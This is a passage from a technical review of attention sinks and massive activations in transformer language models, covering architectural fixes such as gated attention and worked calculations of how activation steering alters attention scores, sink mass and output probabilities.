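Some edits to the sink token don't damage the model. Shi and colleagues argued that the first token's nearly fixed direction makes attention too rigid, and tried to loosen it. In every layer after the massive activations emerge, they masked (set to zero) some channels of the first token's input to attention, choosing those with the largest learned RMSNorm weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10 per cent of the channels raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, and masking 70 per cent still gave 64.63. Masking all of them reduced it to 37.89.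 Their attention maps show that the sink is weaker after masking but still present.

The effect of masking depended heavily on which channels were masked. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, masking 70 per cent of the channels by RMSNorm weight raised accuracy from 86.69 to 87.54 per cent. Masking random channels lowered it to 57.52 per cent, and masking those with the largest activations lowered it to 29.10 per cent, barely above guessing. The first and last results differ so much that the two rules must pick mostly different channels. The RMSNorm mask therefore probably leaves the massive channels alone, and its result doesn't contradict those of zeroing and clamping.

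For mathematics questions, Shi and colleagues applied the mask at a single layer. Even masking every channel there, which wipes out the first token's key and value for that layer, left accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark about the same (20.26 and 20.89 per cent) and lowered it on MATH-500 from 43.00 to 38.33 per cent. The model still worked without its usual sink at one layer, but not when the sink was missing from all the layers that follow. Adding a steering vector is more like removing the sink from all those layers, because what it adds at one layer stays in the residual stream.

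The gains from masking are small and may not generalise. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same edit without further training slightly lowered scores on all five benchmarks.

*BOS Summary* describes a much larger reduction in sink attention. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let BOS attend to later tokens as well as itself at one layer while the model read the prompt, and changed nothing else. BOS then gathered information from the whole prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text, the BOS vector could be used to identify the right prompt out of 500 up to 97 per cent of the time.

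The edit weakened the sink in all five settings where attention was measured, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. Average accuracy still improved, so a trained model can lose much of its sink attention and answer questions better than before. Accuracy reached 60.86 per cent in Llama, against 57.26 for the best alternative method, and 78.62 in Qwen3-VL, against 77.26. The layer was chosen separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions.

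The freed attention went mostly to the image in the Gemma 3 models and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. This was measured while the models processed their prompts, when there was little else to attend to, so where in the prompt the attention went is more informative than its return to the prompt. It's unclear whether the weaker sink helped, because Llama lost the least sink attention but gained more accuracy than Qwen3-VL. Zhu and colleagues note that a BOS token carrying useful information may help even when attention hardly moves.

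Their edit may even have stopped massive activations from forming on BOS. The BOS vector is normally almost constant, but after the edit it varied between prompts about as much as an ordinary token's vector in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and more than that in Qwen3-VL. A middle layer adds far too little to change a vector with massive activations that much, so the edit probably acted before they appeared, by ending the first token's isolation, which turns it towards the trigger direction. If so, two trained models still worked without massive activations on their first token, which neither Llama 2 model could do. Another token may have become the sink instead. Only measurements of the massive channels could confirm any of this.

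### Models trained to do without them

Researchers can remove massive activations much more safely by changing the architecture before training. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra key k′ and value v′, both learned in training and belonging to no token:

output = softmax(q · [k_1, …, k_n, k′] / √d) applied to the values [v_1, …, v_n, v′]

Here q is the current token's query and d is the number of channels in a key. When a head has nothing useful to read from the text, it can attend to k′ instead of the first token. The model predicted text as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Adding a dedicated sink token to the start of every text did not prevent massive activations, because the model still had to produce that token's special key from the residual stream.

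The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter models that the other Sun group trained for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changing one thing at a time. It gives each model's perplexity, share of heads with a sink (using the same 30 per cent threshold as before) and largest activation.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
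| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate on each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

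Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it is added to the residual stream, so no single block can write a value in the thousands. The QKNorm version normalises only the queries and keys instead of the whole input to attention. This nearly eliminated massive activations, which supports the view that they mainly serve to shape queries and keys.

DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each channel separately:

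output_j = tanh(a · h_j), up to learned scaling

where a is a learned number. The output stays between −1 and 1 whatever the input, and one channel has no influence on the others. A huge value can therefore no longer shrink the rest of the vector, and a massive activation loses its use as a way of producing a constant key. The model had very small activations by comparison and more sinks than any other in the table. Its heads still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but found another way to single it out.

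In the last row, from the long-context training described earlier, the largest activation grew tenfold while most sinks vanished. Models can therefore learn sinks without massive activations, or massive activations with few sinks, and predict text equally well either way.

### Gates instead of sinks

A gate lets a head switch itself off directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

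Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

X is the current token's normalised vector and W is a learned matrix. When the entries of X W are very negative, the head's output is almost zero, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

In tests on models with 15 billion parameters, adding the gate reduced the first token's share of all attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the largest activation, averaged over the layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. In one layer with an especially strong sink, attention to the first token fell from 83 to 4 per cent.

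Variants of the gate suggest that heads give up their sinks only when they have another way to switch off for just the token that is currently attending. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate's values to between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token kept 45.1 per cent of the attention and the largest activation was 892. When they gated each token's value vector instead of the head's output, the largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. A gate on the values depends on the token that a head attends to, so it can't switch the head off for just the token that is attending. This is consistent with the gate results in the table, where gates that ignored the input or were shared by all heads left many sinks in place.

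*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) presents evidence on the other side. Vemula suspected that massive activations might arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the place where the model builds its answer, so he trained models of up to 290 million parameters with a separate stream for each purpose. Massive activations still appeared in the answer stream. They were smaller than in an ordinary model but more concentrated on the first token, and a penalty meant to keep that stream sparse concentrated them further.

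Vemula concludes that massive activations have a function rather than being a side effect of architecture. The gating results suggest that this function is to give attention heads somewhere to put unwanted attention. Vemula's models still needed this because they used standard softmax attention, and a second stream doesn't remove the need. But normalising queries and keys did help in the same experiments, reducing the outlier channel from 28 times the typical channel's size to 7 and removing its concentration on the first token, with nearly the same perplexity.

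### Why a finished model can't do the same

An architecture without massive activations works because every part of the model adapts to it during training. The heads learn queries, keys and values that suit whatever sink or gate is available, and later blocks adapt to the resulting outputs. Removing massive activations after training leaves the weights unchanged, so the queries of a sink head still point towards a key that no longer exists. The softmax weights must still sum to one, so the attention goes to other keys that the head was not trained to use as sinks.

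In Li's clamped Llama-3-8B, the share of attention going to ordinary tokens roughly tripled, from 0.325 to 0.951. Heads that had added almost nothing to each token would have added a mix of the whole text instead. The next layer would then have received inputs unlike any in its training and passed worse ones to the layer after it. Only the attention shares were measured, and the effects on the heads and later layers are deduced from them.

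Fine-tuning doesn't easily repair the mismatch. Shi and colleagues added the kind of gates Qiu and colleagues used to already trained Qwen3 models, then fine-tuned them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored 49.45 per cent with gates and 53.61 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scored 52.66 per cent with gates and 60.09 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The new gates also rescale every head's output, so weaker sinks may not have caused the lower scores.

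An experiment by Qiu and colleagues is closer to steering because it changed finished models without retraining them. They adjusted the position encodings of two models so that the models could read longer texts, then tested them on texts of 32,000 tokens. The ordinary model's score fell from 79.50 to 37.94, while the gated model's fell only from 79.77 to 72.88. They suggest that the ordinary model's attention sinks couldn't adapt to the change. The parallel is loose because steering changes the residual stream and not the position encodings, but the result is some evidence that models with sinks are more fragile when something shifts their attention scores.

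Some released models already use these designs. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention and weaker sinks than other models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS gives each attention head a learned sink that isn't tied to any token. The model has no massive activations, and its real tokens don't act as sinks. It does have what the paper calls residual sinks, a few channels that stay large whatever the input and rescale the other channels during normalisation.

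Steering should affect each of these designs differently, though what follows is deduction. In a model like the DynamicTanh one, the sink token's vector is not lengthened by massive activations, so a steering vector of fixed length would turn it much further than in Llama 2 7B. Its sinks should therefore be easier to disrupt, even though it has more of them. In GPT-OSS, a steering vector can't alter the learned sink, but it can change the scores that compete with it, and it could disturb the residual sinks at every token. Gated models have almost no sink, but their gates are computed from the same residual stream that steering changes, so a large enough vector could hold a gate open or shut regardless of the text. Steering a gated and an ungated model with otherwise identical training, at the same relative strength, would show how much of the breakdown depends on having a sink.

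## What does a large added vector do to attention scores?

Most steering vectors are too short to damage the massive activations directly. They could still break an attention sink by changing the ordinary tokens whose queries have to match the sink's key. The size of that change depends on RMSNorm, so we can calculate it. There are few direct measurements of attention under strong residual-stream steering. The example below uses round numbers for illustration, and its implications for real models are deductions.

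### Adding a vector turns a token

Take an ordinary token in the middle layers of a model like Llama 2 7B, after the step-up block has written the massive activations. Let its residual-stream vector h have a length of 30, as in the earlier estimate, and add a steering vector v of length L at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the sum has length √(30² + L²). RMSNorm then removes that length, so the next attention block receives, up to a fixed scale,

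cos(t) · (direction of h) + sin(t) · (direction of v), where tan(t) = L / 30

The ratio L / 30 is the relative strength, and t is the angle between the token's old and new directions, so their cosine similarity is cos(t).

| Length of v | Relative strength | Angle turned | Cosine with old direction | Same cosine for a sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.00 |
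| 300 | 10 | 84° | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The last column assumes a sink of length 1,500 that receives the same vector. This is cautious, since the first token in Llama 2 7B is probably about twice as long. Even the smaller of the two massive tokens in the earlier example, with a length of about 930, would have a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction at L = 300. Adding a vector of that length almost erases an ordinary token's original direction but barely changes the sink's. The queries that match the sink therefore fail at a much smaller L than the sink itself does.

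A right angle is a reasonable assumption for an unrelated vector, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. If h and v instead have a cosine of c, and the relative strength is r, then

cosine with old direction = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

At a relative strength of 1, this gives 0.87 for c = 0.5 and 0.50 for c = −0.5. Steering a token away from something it already represents therefore turns it further than steering it towards that thing. The token turns towards v but never past it, however long v is. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) also describes vector addition before RMSNorm as a rotation of less than 180 degrees in the plane of the activation and the vector.

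If RMSNorm removes a vector's length, only its direction should matter. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found this nearly true for concepts in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well from normalised vectors as from raw ones, but performed near chance when given only the length.

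Length did affect fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each token's vector to a chosen cosine with the steering direction, then changed only its length. At a cosine of 0.7, their strongest setting, which roughly corresponds to a relative strength of 1 in the table, keeping the original length could raise perplexity sharply. Making each vector 20 per cent longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test split, and modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason is that the size of later blocks' updates doesn't depend on the length of the residual stream, so these updates rotate a longer vector less.

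### One row of attention

The query matrix acts on each part of this mixture separately, so a steered token's query is cos(t) times the old query plus sin(t) times the query v would produce alone. The attention scores combine with the same weights.

Consider a text of 100 tokens, in which one sink has a logit gap of 8 over each of the other 99, whose scores are all zero. The sink mass is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or 0.97. Now steer the attending token and hold all the keys fixed. The new logit gap is

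8 cos(t) + g sin(t)

where g is the gap that a query made of v alone would have. The table gives the resulting sink mass for three values of g.

| Relative strength | g = −8 | g = 0 | g = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With g = 0, a query made of v matches every key equally well. At a relative strength of 10, the logit gap is only 0.8 and the sink receives 2 per cent of the attention, compared with 1 per cent under an even split. This attention spread raises the entropy of the row from 0.29 to 4.60 nats, equivalent to going from 1.3 equally attended tokens to 99.

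With g = +8, the sink receives 98 per cent of the attention. This is attention collapse, in which attention concentrates on one or a few tokens regardless of the input. The head can no longer switch on, but measuring sink mass alone would not reveal this, because the sink mass is almost the same as without steering. Under very strong steering, every token has nearly the same query, so a head like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B might keep attending to BOS even after an apostrophe.

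A negative g removes the sink at a much lower relative strength. With g = −8, the sink has lost most of its attention at a relative strength of 0.5, and the two parts of the gap cancel exactly at 1.

Sinks should be easier to dislodge in long conversations, unless the logit gap grows with the length of the text. In the example with g = 0, the sink mass falls to one half at a relative strength of about 1.4. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same logit gap, the sink mass starts at 0.75 and reaches one half at a relative strength of 0.6.

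### What decides between spread and collapse

As v gets longer, the logit gap approaches g, so the effect on each head's attention depends on how its keys relate to v. Heads in the same layer have different matrices, so one vector could make some spread their attention and others concentrate it.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, derived the effect for a simpler intervention that adds a vector u directly to a head's queries, with strength λ. For any two tokens a and b,

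change in (score of a − score of b) = λ · u · (key of a − key of b) / √d

where d is the number of channels in a key. A vector that matches all keys equally changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

They also measured how this kind of steering changes attention on tasks such as mathematics and reasoning. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80 per cent of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and large shifts became more common as λ rose. This is evidence that a related intervention spreads attention across more tokens. In a sink head, the most attended tokens should include the sink, but the measure doesn't distinguish the sink from tokens that carry useful information.

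When someone adds a vector directly to the queries, the logit gaps between tokens grow in proportion to λ, so attention eventually concentrates on the token with the best-matching key. RMSNorm prevents this unlimited growth when the vector is added to the residual stream instead. Sun and colleagues prove that no entry of a normalised vector can exceed the square root of its number of channels, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B, before the learned weights are applied. The queries therefore have a maximum length, and the logit gap levels off at g.

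In a sink head, the queries of nearly all ordinary tokens match the sink's key regardless of meaning, so the match must come from something the tokens share. A difference-of-means vector contains little of what tokens share, so its g should usually be well below 8 and could be positive or negative. If so, attention should spread out more often than it collapses onto the sink.

Reversing the sign of α would test this account. Replacing v with −v in a query made of v negates the query, so its gap changes from g to −g. If steering a model strongly towards a trait makes a head collapse onto the sink, steering it equally strongly away from that trait should make the same head lose its sink.

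### When the keys move too

Residual-stream steering changes keys as well as queries. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect by itself, as Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, proved, because every score in the row shifts by the same amount. RMSNorm complicates this by also shrinking whatever distinguished the keys before. Two steered tokens whose vectors began at right angles end up with a cosine similarity of

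L² / (30² + L²) = sin²(t)

This is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.99 for L = 15, 30 and 300. At the largest strength, the tokens have almost the same key, so heads can distinguish them only by position. Barbero and colleagues argued that too much mixing makes tokens indistinguishable over many layers, and a large enough steering vector could do the same in one step.

Suppose one ordinary token's key originally scored 5 points above another's for a given query. After v turns the query and both keys, only cos²(t) of this difference remains, which is 2.5 points at a relative strength of 1 and 0.05 points at 10. If the two keys also scored differently against the query computed from v, that second difference is multiplied by cos(t) · sin(t). This factor is about 0.1 at a relative strength of 10, so the second difference shrinks less than the first.

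Attention is therefore unlikely to collapse onto an ordinary token. With fixed keys, g = 0 and a relative strength of 10, a token whose key scored 8 points higher than any other against the query of v would receive 97 per cent of the attention. When the keys change too, its lead shrinks to 0.8 points and it receives 2 per cent.

The sink is an exception because its massive activations keep its key nearly fixed. It now competes with 99 almost identical keys made mostly of v. Let p be the score of v's query against v's own key, and suppose that ordinary keys still score zero against v's query, that v's key scores zero against the old query, and that nobody steers the sink itself. The logit gap becomes

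8 cos(t) + g sin(t) − p sin²(t)

At a relative strength of 10 with g = +8, the sink mass is 0.98 if p = 0, 0.55 if p = 4 and 0.02 if p = 8. So attention collapses onto the sink only if v's query matches the sink's key clearly better than it matches v's own key. This requirement makes it even more likely that attention will spread out.

Steering changes the values of the steered tokens in the same proportions as their keys. At a relative strength of 10, a head that spreads its attention evenly would write almost the same vector at every token, mostly the value produced by v. A head whose attention had collapsed onto an unsteered sink would write almost nothing. Neither would pass on much information from the prompt, but only the first would push the residual stream further in a direction set by v.

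Experiments with more moderate steering suggest that changes to values matter more than changes to attention scores. Torop and colleagues steered the queries and values of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B separately, and recorded the largest strength at which at most 3 per cent of answers were incoherent or ungrammatical. The limit for queries was 3 to 8 times the limit for values. When they instead steered the normalised input to attention, which changes queries and values by the same multiple, the limit was close to the one for values alone. As strength increased, the altered values therefore seem to have ruined the text before the altered queries could. Unlike residual-stream steering, these additions came after RMSNorm, so they did not shrink the original queries.

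Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B towards or away from refusing requests. They then repeated this with every attention score frozen at its unsteered value, and steering performance fell by only 8.83 per cent across the three models. They also traced which connections inside the models carried the effect, and almost none of the most important ones led to queries or keys.

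So steering at ordinary strengths hardly needs to change where heads attend. This agrees with the example, where a relative strength of 0.5 with g = 0 reduces the sink mass only from 0.97 to 0.93. Attention may still be disrupted at higher strengths. Freezing the scores only tests whether their changes help produce the intended behaviour, so damage to other abilities could go unnoticed.

### What the example leaves out

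The example assumes that all ordinary tokens have activation vectors of the same length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the lengths for prompts' final tokens were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. Adding a fixed vector changes the direction of short vectors more than long ones, so in Gemma some tokens might stop attending to the sink well before others. The example also ignores position. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, g and p vary with the distance between tokens. Even if every steered token had the same content, a head could still favour nearby ones, so its attention need not become perfectly even.

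Architecture could change the result in either direction. Some models also normalise each query and key. If a head's matrix turned v into a very short query, that step would restore the old query almost completely, and the sink would survive much stronger steering. Steering doesn't shrink GPT-2's query bias, so the part of the sink that depends on that bias should also survive stronger steering. The sink would be less protected in the model that Sun and colleagues trained with sandwich normalisation. The largest activation in that model was only 520, and adding a vector of length 300 to a sink of about that length would reduce its cosine with its old direction to 0.87, instead of 0.98.

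All the calculations describe only the first attention block after the steering layer. Later blocks receive disturbed inputs and add disturbed updates, which could make the damage worse. However, Vu and Nguyen found that residual-stream vectors grow steadily longer through the layers of Qwen2.5 7B, so the relative strength of a vector added once should decline with depth. Steering before the step-up block could change whether massive activations form, and a vector with large entries in the massive channels could make an ordinary token resemble a sink.

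### The limit of very strong steering

At extreme strengths, the theorem mentioned earlier, that the output stops depending on the prompt, replaces these approximations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues considered a transformer steered at every position of the prompt, at one layer. The residual stream that reaches the end of the model is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the residual stream before steering and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later blocks add. Each of these blocks works on a normalised input, whose size stays limited however large α becomes, so R(α) stays below some constant. Only αv keeps growing. The whole sum eventually points along v, and the final normalisation removes its length:

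output scores → W · RMSNorm(v) as α → +∞

Here W is the matrix that turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. For α → −∞, −v replaces v in the formula. The prompt affects only h and R(α), and both become negligible as |α| grows. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt, so its average loss on a large body of text levels off.

The proof's only assumption about attention is that its output is bounded, so the limit is the same whether the sinks survive, lose their attention or capture all of it. A prompt can lose its influence simply because v is much larger than everything else in the residual stream.

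Attention patterns stop mattering once the added vector v is much longer than the sink's own vector, because the sink then turns towards v as well and every token has the same value. Attention weights sum to one, so each head writes that value however it divides its attention. In the example, whether attention spreads or collapses can therefore matter only at intermediate strengths, roughly from L = 30, where the queries begin to attend less to the sink, to several thousand, where the sink itself has turned.

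The theorem doesn't give the value of α at which the limit becomes a good approximation. The constant that bounds R(α) can be very large, since the step-down block in Llama 2 7B has to write values above 2,000 to cancel the first token's massive activations.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They made steering vectors for 12 concepts, including depression, mathematics and flattery, and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. The loss rose in a U-shape on either side of α = 0 and levelled off at large positive and negative values, as the theorem predicts. They plotted the loss against raw α, so the curves don't show the relative strength at which it starts to level off.

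The predictions also held for individual tokens. As α increased, the probability of most concept-related words rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising until they dominated. These dominant words were usually related to the concept, as in the earlier example of joy, which is consistent with a limit that depends only on W and v. The results matched the predictions less closely when the vector was added at early layers, where the dominant tokens often had little to do with the concept.

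They explain the U-shape with a much simpler model, which has no attention and just assigns a vector to each context and multiplies it by W. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(α M(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept than in those without it. Because a fully trained model is already at its lowest loss, a small positive or negative α raises the loss in proportion to α². So neither the initial damage nor the final plateau requires attention to fail.

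Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar levelling off in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each question they compared two answers, one expressing a trait and the other its opposite. The model's preference for the first answer rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths, then bent and flattened. The combined probability of both answers, which they used to measure general competence, was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and then stabilised.

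They attribute this to steering that pushes activations out of the region the model encountered in training. In their account, the model's ability to use an activation declines with steering strength m according to

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / c)^(−p)

where m₀, c and p are numbers fitted to the data, separately for positive and negative m. The fits were very close, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But a curve with this many adjustable numbers can fit data well even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

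Normalisation alone produces a curve of the same form. When m₀ = 0 and p = ½, D(m) equals the cos(t) of the worked example. A vector that isn't at right angles to the residual stream only moves m₀ away from zero. The preference formula then describes a fixed linear measurement of the normalised vector. This measurement rises almost in a straight line and flattens once v dominates. The fitted values of p may well differ from ½ because many layers lie between the steered vector and the answer, but RMSNorm could still account for much of the shape of both curves, whatever happens to the attention sinks.

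## Does it matter which tokens and layers are steered?

A steering vector of fixed length barely changes the direction of a sink token's hidden state in the middle layers, because massive activations make that hidden state so long. The change can be larger if the steering code scales the vector to the length of each token's hidden state, or if it steers the first few layers, before the massive activations appear. The model stores part of what it computes while reading a prompt and reuses it while answering, so a change to the sink during reading can last for the whole answer. Few steering experiments have measured sinks, so the sink figures below are deductions unless they come from a named experiment.

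### Scaling the vector to each token

Under per-token scaling, a relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 15 to an ordinary token of length 30, and a vector of length 750 to a sink of length 1,500. Both tokens turn by 27 degrees.

Steering the sink token barely changes its massive activations. A vector of length 750, spread evenly over 4,096 channels, adds about 12 to each, which is small compared with a value above 1,000. But the sink's other channels typically hold values around 0.2. After steering, they hold about 12, and together they make up a large part of the vector that reaches the attention heads. Checking only the massive channels would miss this change.

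The sink's key drifts as a result. It becomes cos(t) times the old key plus sin(t) times the key that v would produce alone. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with a logit gap of 8, turning every token by the same angle t changes the gap to

8 cos²(t) + g sin(t) cos(t)

where g is again the gap for a query made of v alone. With a fixed-length vector the first term was 8 cos(t), which shrinks more slowly.

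The sink's value changes even more. The value matrix normally makes it short, but there is no reason to expect the matrix to do the same to v. Suppose the sink's value is a tenth as long as an ordinary one, and v alone would produce a value of ordinary length at right angles to the sink's. At a relative strength of 0.5, the sink's value becomes more than four times as long, and nearly all of it comes from v. Every token that attends to the sink then receives this value, so what Fesser and colleagues call a no-op sink has become a broadcast sink.

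*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows that adding the same vector to every token's value adds the same term to a head's output, whatever the attention pattern, because attention weights sum to one. The derivation ignores the normalisation before attention. With normalisation, the result still holds if the steering vector is scaled in proportion to each token's length and is at right angles to every token, because all tokens then turn by the same angle. A fixed-length steering vector barely changes the sink's value, so a sink head passes on little of the vector beyond what it collects from the few other tokens it attends to.

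The table compares the two rules for g = 0, with v's query and key not matching. The last two columns show how much of v's value the head writes to each token, where 1 is the length of an ordinary value.

| Relative strength at ordinary tokens | Sink mass, fixed length | Sink mass, scaled | v's value written, fixed length | v's value written, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
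| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At a relative strength of 0.5, the sink still receives most of the attention under both rules, but scaling makes the head write about eleven times as much of v's value. Some of this may help the steering. When Cheng and colleagues passed refusal vectors through the value and output matrices of individual heads and translated the results into vocabulary, they found meaningful tokens even for some vectors that were uninterpretable in their raw form. But a sink head would now add that output at every token, including those where it normally does nothing.

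Scaling can leave the sink with a larger share of attention than a fixed-length vector does. If v's query matches v's own key, a fixed-length vector raises the attention scores of ordinary tokens but not the sink's. Scaling adds the same key to the sink as well, so the ordinary tokens gain no advantage. With a match of p = 4 in the earlier notation and a relative strength of 1, the sink mass is 0.28 with a fixed length and 0.36 with scaling.

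Anyone with access to the model can check how much a particular vector changes the sink by running the steered model on BOS alone. BOS attends only to itself, so this run gives the exact keys and values that BOS will have in any prompt under the same steering settings.

### Experiments that change the sink

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) ran the closest test of an altered sink value in *SinkTrack*, where they tried to make models remember their prompts by storing information in BOS. They first replaced BOS's stored value with an average of the prompt's embeddings or image features, and the model produced meaningless output. When they instead blended the average into BOS's residual-stream vector, the model kept working and its benchmark scores improved.

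RMSNorm may explain the difference, because massive activations make it shrink anything blended into the residual stream, while a replaced value reaches the head's output at full strength. Per-token scaling would then fall between the two edits, since it overcomes this shrinking but keeps much of the original vector. The replacement was also harsher than steering, because raw embeddings and image features don't have the form that a head's output matrix normally receives.

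How much more a scaled vector adds at the sink depends on how long the sink's activation is relative to those of other tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the spread of activation lengths three quarters of the way through several models, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it was 8 per cent for the last tokens of prompts, 12.5 per cent for generated tokens and 140 per cent for all prompt tokens together. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct the figures were 7, 11 and 479 per cent. The researchers attribute the large figures to sink positions at the start of the prompt. In a 100-token prompt with one sink and all other activations equally long, a spread of 140 per cent would mean the sink's activation was about 17 times as long as the others, and 479 per cent would mean it was about 94 times as long.

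Their steering results give mixed evidence on whether rotating the sink token's activation does harm. One of their methods rotates every token's activation by the same angle. Another adds a fixed-length vector and then restores each activation's original length, which should barely change the sink's direction. They adjusted both methods to the same average alignment with the steering direction, and the equal-angle rotation raised perplexity far more at high strengths. Damage to the sink could explain this, but so could the methods' different effects on ordinary tokens.

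A third method, however, combined strong steering with relatively low perplexity. It gives each token whatever addition brings its activation vector to a chosen cosine with the steering direction, so the addition grows in proportion to the vector's length. Aparin and Gaintseva mention no exception for the first token. Per-token scaling therefore needn't ruin a model even when it includes the sink, at least when only the last quarter of the layers comes after the steering.

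### Prompt tokens, output tokens or both

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared steering at different token positions in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each choice of tokens, they looked for the smallest multiplier that corrupted most answers. The multipliers in the table are therefore approximate breaking points rather than safe settings.

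| Steered tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Both models tolerated a multiplier 10 to 16 times smaller when the vector was added to the whole prompt than when it was added only to the last prompt token. Gao and colleagues mention no exception for BOS, so they presumably steered it too. Damage to BOS is unlikely to explain the difference in Llama 2, because they used the same vector for every token and steered at layers 16 and 24, where massive activations protect the first token. A multiplier of 5 is also only a sixteenth of what the last prompt token tolerated.

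The number of altered tokens is a simpler but incomplete explanation. Steering only the last prompt token leaves the rest of the prompt in its original form for the model to read. But steering the output altered up to 32 tokens, and the models tolerated it just as well as steering one. Unlike output steering, prompt steering alters the only copy of the question.

When only the prompt is steered, generated tokens never receive the vector directly. Their quality can still suffer because they attend to the prompt or continue text that is already degraded. Attention therefore probably transmitted much of the damage. This could happen even with every sink intact, if the values it brought in consisted largely of v or the altered keys were too similar to distinguish.

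The results for output tokens also suggest that prompt steering at a multiplier of 5 probably didn't fail because turned queries attended less to the sink. Output steering at 40 should turn the queries of generated tokens much further from the sink than prompt steering at 5 turns those of prompt tokens, yet most answers were still readable. However, the answers were short, which may make output steering look less harmful than it is. Later tokens can attend to earlier steered ones, so the damage could build up over a longer text.

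Repeating the test on the whole prompt with the sink left unsteered would settle the sink's role, but the experimenter would have to choose the right token to skip. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped BOS with the token at position 16. BOS still acted as a sink at position 16. In Llama 2 7B, the first position also remained a sink, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.93 before the swap. When BOS is not the first token, skipping BOS is therefore different from skipping the first position.

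### Early, middle and late layers

The next table converts the step-up and step-down blocks reported by Sun and colleagues into layers.

| Model | Layers | Written in layer | Cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

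Before the step-up block, the first token has no massive activations yet, so even a fixed-length steering vector rotates its hidden state as far as any other token's. The block responds to the square of the hidden state's alignment with the trigger direction. If the steering vector v is at right angles to both the hidden state and the trigger direction, a relative strength of r therefore divides the massive activations by 1 + r². A value of 2,600 would fall to 1,300 at a relative strength of 1, 260 at 3 and about 26 at 10.

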